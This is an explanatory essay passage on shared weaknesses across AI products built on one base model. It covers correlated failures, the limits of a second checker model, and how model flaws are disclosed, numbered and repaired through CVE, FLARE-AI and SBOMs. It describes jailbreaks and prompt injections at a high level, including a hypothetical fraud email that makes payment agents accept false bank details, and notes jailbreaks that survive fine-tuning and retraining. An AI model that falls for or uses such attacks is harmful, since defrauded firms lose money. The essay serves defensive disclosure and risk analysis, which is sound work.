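Engineers met this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

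Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

The experiment shows that separate authorship doesn't justify multiplying two versions' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. A second version may still be useful, since joint failures were rare. Multiplying the rates is probably even less justified for language models, because their developers draw on much of the same public text, and when attackers deliberately look for awkward inputs.

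In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove limits on how far training can make models' errors independent. They study how often every classifier in a group of simple yes-or-no classifiers gets the same input wrong. They separate the shared errors caused by gaps in the training data from those caused by random choices during training.

Gaps in the training data are hard to fix by training more classifiers. Suppose a certain kind of fraud makes up one in 1,000 of the cases from which a firm draws its training examples. A sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none ($0.999^{1000}$), and every classifier trained on such a sample may miss that fraud. Reducing the chance of drawing such a sample to 5% takes about 3,000 examples, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method avoids this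 need for extra data, which grows with the logarithm of how rare the joint failure has to be.

Errors that come from random choices are easier to reduce, because the firm can train again on the same data with fresh randomness. Let $q$ be the chance that a single classifier gets a particular input wrong, and let $\rho$ be the chance that its answer would change if the sample changed but the random choices stayed the same. With probability at least $1-\sqrt{\rho}$, the chance that all $k$ classifiers are wrong is then at most

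$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the bound is 0.24% for five classifiers but 9% for two, only slightly below the 10% for one. Fresh randomness seems to help less against jailbreaks than the formula might suggest, since most of the shared weaknesses in Chang and colleagues' experiments remained when the random seed changed.

Cohen and colleagues also consider classifiers that share a pretrained base. If $q_B$ is the chance of an error for a classifier fine-tuned from base $B$, and the fine-tuning runs are otherwise independent, then

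$$\mathbb{E}[q_B^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}[q_B])^k$$

The left side is the chance that all $k$ classifiers fail when they share one randomly chosen base, and the right side is the chance when each base is chosen separately. Suppose a trick never works on products built on five of every six bases, but works 60% of the time on products built on the sixth. On average, it works on a product 10% of the time. It works on both of two products 1% of the time if their bases are chosen separately and 6% of the time if they share a base, as in the two-model example. Cohen and colleagues add that repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't repair a blind spot that comes from the base.

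The theorems cover ordinary errors on random inputs, so they don't predict how often attacks will succeed. They do give a reason to doubt a supplier's claim that several models fine-tuned from one base are independent checks.

### What diversity costs

A second supplier means a second contract, another company that sees the firm's data, and another model that can change without warning. It also means more testing. If 10% of attacks beat the agent, the firm needs to run about 400 attacks to find 40 that it can then try on the checker. It has to repeat these tests whenever either supplier updates its model, so four updates a year from each would mean eight rounds of testing.

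Requiring both models to agree also blocks more legitimate work. If each model independently stops 5% of genuine payments, the pair will stop nearly 10%. Independence makes the pair safer against attackers, but it also increases the number of genuine payments stopped.

The alternative model may also be worse. Suppose the best model on the market falls for 10% of attacks and the best one from another family falls for 30%. A firm that replaces its only model with the weaker one for variety triples its own rate of successful attacks. If the firm uses both models and both must approve an action, the system is no more vulnerable than the stronger model alone, but the weaker model adds no protection if it falls for every attack that fools the stronger one. If either model can act alone, the system's failure rate is at least 30%, and it reaches 37% if the failures are independent.

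A second model is therefore worth considering mainly to check actions that the firm can't limit in other ways, and only if joint tests show that it catches what the first one misses. Many actions have a cheaper check that shares no weights or training data with any model, such as payment software that uses only the account number on file.

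## Reporting and repairing a flaw that many products share

Payment software that takes account numbers only from the supplier file protects the firm that uses it, but the thief's email may still work on other firms' agents. Suppose a security researcher testing that firm's agent finds a wording that makes agents on the same base model accept false claims about bank details. About 300 firms run such agents, and the researcher has to decide whom to tell. Software engineers have an established routine for reporting and repairing flaws that many products share, but it works much less well for models.

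### A flaw in a software library

Suppose 300 accounting products include the same library for reading PDF invoices, and a researcher finds that a specially made invoice causes the library to run an attacker's commands. The researcher tells the library's maintainers privately. The two agree to keep the flaw secret while the maintainers write a fix, and then both publish the details. Engineers call this *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*.

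The flaw also gets a *CVE identifier*, the standard public number for a software vulnerability, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Numbering authorities, many of them software suppliers, assign these numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. Under these rules, all 300 products share one number because they are vulnerable through the same code. If an authority finds a flaw in a library that its own product uses, it has to notify the library's supplier and, if that supplier is also an authority, let it assign the number.

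The public record lists the versions that have the flaw, for example 2.0 to 2.6. Each product's builder checks which version the product uses, installs 2.7 and reruns its tests. The repair may be a single line of code. The researcher's invoice, which worked every time on version 2.6, fails every time on 2.7, and a programmer can read the changed line to see why.

At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard in practice to connect a library's flaw to the products it affects. A product may also include a library without using the faulty part. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reports that a pilot began in April to explore how suppliers could add information about a flaw's effect on their own products.

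### The same steps for a base model

The researcher can write to the developer of the base model, but not to the 300 firms, because nobody has a list of them. A firm that finds the base model in its inventory should test its own product, because the model's name alone doesn't show whether the product is vulnerable. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, 36–89% of working jailbreaks survived fine-tuning, depending on the model and the attack.

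Repair is harder too. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Redefining its purpose could mean adding a warning to the documentation that the model can't judge whether a change of bank details is genuine. The warning would help people building new products but wouldn't change products already running. Adding a filter or changing the system prompt is quicker than retraining but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

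Suppose the researcher's email worked in 30% of attempts before retraining and fails in all 150 afterwards. The true success rate could still be about 2%. The model may also have learned to reject that particular wording and little else, so the developer has to test new wordings of the same false claim. The developer also has to check that the model still accepts genuine changes from suppliers, since an agent that rejects every change is useless.

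The provider of a hosted model can repair every product that calls the current version at once, whereas a new release of open weights leaves the old copies unrepaired. Descendants are a further problem. If a firm uses an adapter, its weights are $W + BA$, and it could try attaching the same adapter to the repaired base:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} + BA$$

A firm that trained a low-rank adapter $BA$ can add it to the repaired base model if the weight matrices still have the same shape. But training fitted $BA$ to the old weights $W$, so the combination may work less well and may bring back the weakness. A firm that fine-tuned all the weights will usually have to repeat the fine-tuning.

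| Step | Software library | Hosted base model | Open-weight base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The maintainers | The provider | The developer, who can't change users' copies |
| Finding affected products | Compare version numbers | The provider knows its direct customers, but not always their products | Users have to identify themselves and test |
| Repair | A code change | Retraining, a filter, or a changed prompt | Retraining, or limits and filters that each builder adds |
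| Test | The attack fails every time | The success rate falls, on new wordings too | The same, repeated for each descendant |
| Delivery | Each builder installs an update | The provider changes the service | Each builder replaces its model and repeats its own training |

### When a model weakness gets a CVE number

The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that lets someone break a security policy. A numbering authority may not decide whether to assign a CVE number solely on the basis that a product uses AI or runs in the cloud.

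| Weakness | CVE number? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a model file runs hidden commands | Yes | The loading software has an ordinary flaw |
| Injected text makes a published product leak data | Often | The builder can change the product, as with EchoLeak |
| A text gets past an injection filter | Normally no | The rules exclude getting round detection that is inherently imperfect |
| Someone altered a model to make it malicious | Possibly | The rules leave this to the authority's judgement |
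| A firm's private agent obeys a false claim | Normally no | The product was never publicly available |
| A base model tends to believe false claims | Disputed | It is unclear whether this is a flaw in the model or in how products use it |

The last row matters most for shared models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that an authority should ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE number would help users repair it. NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from AI chips, thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no, with a possible exception for deliberately planted backdoors. It compares a misled model to a database hit by SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application that passes on the attacker's input.

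The comparison only partly supports NVIDIA's conclusion, because a programmer can make the application safe with a parameterised query, while a builder has nothing as complete for a language model. Under the CVE rules, products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality each get their own number if a secure way to use it exists. Otherwise, a single number covers them all. Payment software can use the model's output safely by taking account numbers from the supplier file, so each published payment product would get its own number. But no known method guarantees that the contract assistant's summary mentions the penalty clause, so the rule, read literally, might call for a single number for the model itself.

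The CVE Program's AI working group leans towards NVIDIA's view. It told the CVE Board (2025) in October that most issues arise in applications of AI models, and it was drafting a guide to when prompt injection and unsafe model files should get a CVE number.

NVIDIA is probably right that builders would learn nothing from a number for "this model can be misled." Such a number would also be hard to retire, because most repairs of models are incomplete and the rules let an authority assign another number to any insecurity that remains after a fix. A number would be more useful if one release had an unusually bad weakness that the next release largely removed. Builders still running the old weights would then have a reason to replace them, which would change the answer to NVIDIA's question about whether a number helps users.

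Earlier cases don't settle whether a flaw in a machine-learning model should get a CVE number. Cattell and colleagues describe an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that got one because its scores could help an attacker build a copy of its model. But when researchers found a way round the malware detector from Cylance, another security company, a coordination body issued only a notice, without a CVE number.

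Companies also apply the rules differently. The policy OpenAI (2025) published in November excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, and says the company will generally not reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though it fixed the flaw on its servers and customers had nothing to install. OpenAI's approach saves customers from reading about flaws they can't fix, but it means a search of the CVE list will miss much of what goes wrong in hosted products.

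The list does contain some prompt injections. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows 29 vulnerabilities in the class for software that passes input to a language model without first making it safe. One is in GitLab, a platform for software development. The record that CIRCL reproduces gives exact ranges of affected versions, such as 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, so a customer can tell whether to update. This works because GitLab has its own version numbers, regardless of which model it calls.

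Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received temporary authority to assign CVE numbers. The pilot covers flaws that their models find in certain software, not weaknesses in the models themselves. It may still affect the reporting of model weaknesses indirectly, because participants at the July forum said AI tools were already flooding reviewers with reports, including many duplicates and false alarms.

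### Getting one report to everyone it concerns

Cattell and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI needs a broader process, called *coordinated flaw disclosure*. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, whether or not anyone can exploit it. Developers would publish that intent and scope in extended model documentation, and could widen the scope when people found common uses the developer had not foreseen. An automated process would help reproduce reported problems, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

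Developers need a stated scope because every model makes mistakes. Cattell and colleagues point out that reporting one spam message in an inbox is of little use, whereas reporting a repeatable way past the spam filter is valuable. Similarly, if the researcher's email fooled one agent once, the developer might reasonably call it bad luck.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 that showed how hard it is to judge reports of flaws. The 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and submitted 200 reports. Most participants tried jailbreaks, and reviewers most often rejected reports for showing only a single example of a known kind of failure. The organisers then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure, but so many single jailbreaks came in that they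 stopped paying for them after the first day. One participant, frustrated at first, learned to show general failures and earned $2,350.

Some of the reports also turned out to concern how OLMo was connected to its guard model. When the guard model detected a harmful request, the software asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier than if the software had inserted a guaranteed refusal. Participants couldn't see this. The researcher with the payment email could make the same mistake and blame the base model for a fault in one firm's software.

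In 2025, Shayne Longpre and other researchers called for better ways for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues followed this in June 2026 with *FLARE-AI*, which surveys 12 reporting systems and presents a working alternative. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The surveyed forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. Only two systems, Google's and that of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, included a question about whether the flaw was already public.

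Eight of the 12 systems coordinated in some way with other organisations, but recipients don't pass reports on by default. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same weakness. The person who finds a flaw therefore has to notify each company separately.

FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. The form has six required fields, and further questions appear only where they apply, such as when someone could misuse the flaw deliberately. FLARE-AI then produces a report that other software can read. The reporter chooses which developers, security agencies and databases receive it, or can download it without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, because a central store would be an obvious target for attackers looking for unrepaired flaws.

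For the payment email, FLARE-AI could notify the base model's developer, a coordination body and the makers of other models in a few minutes, but not the 300 firms. It therefore helps more when several developers have the same weakness than when one developer's weakness is in hundreds of products. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning, hosted access or shared training data to future work, and they haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

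An earlier case shows that telling every developer isn't enough either. In *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, the CERT Coordination Center (2025) described jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. It notified five of the seven companies in its vendor list on 6 March, 50 days before it published the notice on 25 April. It notified X on 8 April, 17 days before publication. By then, only DeepSeek had sent a statement for publication, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The notice also says that various companies had changed their services but doesn't name them, so customers couldn't tell from it whether the models behind their own products were safe.

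### Whether to publish

Publishing a flaw is the only way to warn builders whom nobody can identify, but it also informs attackers. Under the CVE rules, an authority should disclose a vulnerability if other parties need to act on it or assess their risk. OpenAI asks people who report technical vulnerabilities not to publish details until a solution or "sufficient mitigation" is in place. These positions are compatible when a repair takes a few weeks, but they conflict when a repair only lowers an attack's success rate, because people can disagree for months about whether that is sufficient.

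The better choice depends largely on how fast builders act. Suppose that thieves who already know the wording rob $b$ firms a month, and that publication raises this to $A$ in the first month. If a fraction $f$ of the remaining vulnerable firms make repairs each month, and attacks fall on firms at random, publication leads to fewer thefts over $T$ months when

$$\frac{A\,[1-(1-f)^T]}{f} < bT$$

In an invented example, there are 10 thefts a month while a flaw is secret and 50 in the first month after publication. Over a year, secrecy leads to 120 thefts. Publication leads to about 100 if half the remaining vulnerable firms fix the flaw each month, and about 233 if only a fifth do. The example ignores firms that discover the flaw themselves, but it shows that publication can lead to fewer thefts than secrecy if firms respond quickly enough.

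For a hosted model, the provider can repair the service first and publish the flaw afterwards, so the delay is short and most customers need to do nothing. For open weights, $f$ may stay low for years. The case for publishing is still strong, because the firms have no other way to learn of the flaw, and a thief can search a private copy for it even if nobody publishes.

A compromise is to publish the affected models and a defence but withhold the attack. The researcher could report that agents on this base model accept false claims about bank details, and recommend that payment software ignore account numbers in emails. Builders can follow that advice without seeing the attack email. A skilled thief can use the report to search for a working attack on a copy of the model, so withholding the email mainly delays less skilled thieves.

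### Knowing which model a product uses

A warning helps only those firms that know they use the model. For ordinary software, firms can keep a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners in other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaces an older American standard.

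The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes a 2023 statement from CISA that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should cover models and their dependencies, including data. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its first guidance on how to do this, to supplement the general SBOM list. According to TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*, the additions include the model's identity, properties of its datasets and the infrastructure it depends on. The guidance is voluntary, as CyberMaterial's *CISA releases AI SBOM guidance* points out, so a supplier that wants to keep its base model secret can ignore it.

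For the payment firm, a useful entry would name the base model and its exact release, the firm's own fine-tuning run, any adapter, the harness and the system prompt. It would also record that the checker runs on the same base. A family name such as "Qwen" or "GPT" wouldn't be enough, since the attacks described earlier often worked on one member of a family and not on another.

Such an entry is hard to check. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file, can prove that two copies of the weights are identical. But changing even one weight gives an unrelated code, so a hash can't show that one model descends from another. Tests that compare models' answers can suggest ancestry, but *One Token Is Enough* got the family wrong about two times in five. An inventory therefore depends mostly on suppliers disclosing which models they built on, and Cursor at first didn't disclose this.

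### Updates, withdrawals and fixed versions

A provider that controls a shared model can repair every product built on it at once, but it can also break them all. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (2023), David C warned firms that the model behind the interface they call might change and break their existing prompts, or disappear altogether.

Suppose an update that makes a model more suspicious of emails has a 1% chance of breaking any given product, and 300 products use it. If these failures are independent, three products break on average, and there is a 95% chance that at least one does ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). If the products all rely on the same behaviour, the update may instead have a 99% chance of breaking none of them and a 1% chance of breaking all 300.

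Some providers offer *fixed versions*, which keep the same weights until an announced end date. This lets the payment firm test a new version before switching to it. Until it switches, the firm is exposed to the old version's weaknesses, and a thief who has an attack on that version can still use it. The provider can reduce the danger by putting a filter in front of the old version, though this also changes the service slightly.

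Without fixed versions, investigators may not be able to find out what happened. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model often can't see its version and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the provider has repaired it. If the timber merchant reports a missing payment in June, the firm may no longer have access to the model that approved it in May. Recording the version with each payment would at least show which other payments that version handled.

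Withdrawing a model can have wider effects than a flaw in it, because withdrawal also stops products that no one has attacked. If the payment firm's agent and checker both ran on the same hosted model, the firm would lose both when the provider shut it down. A clerk who can still make payments by hand therefore protects the firm against a shutdown as well as against theft. Open weights are safer in this respect, since the developer can't take back a copy that the firm has downloaded.

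### Legal duties to report

Most reporting laws cover harm that has already happened. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which they say applies to high-risk AI systems, as an example of the incident reporting that governments are beginning to require. They define an incident as a real event that has caused harm, a loss or a breach of policy. The researcher's email isn't an incident under that definition until a thief uses it, and many of the 300 payment agents may not count as high-risk.

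A duty to report incidents also covers only the incidents that someone notices. If 120 firms lose money and 20 discover why, a regulator could receive at most 20 reports. The regulator could connect those reports only if each named the base model, and some of the firms may not know which base model their product uses.

Rules on vulnerability disclosure can apply before anyone suffers a loss. According to Cattell and colleagues, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure process, and the EU's NIS 2 Directive requires the same of organisations that run critical infrastructure. A manufacturer could still argue that a model's tendency to believe false claims isn't a vulnerability, much as NVIDIA does. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports in the form that particular regulators want, so a firm with a legal duty to report would have to file separately.
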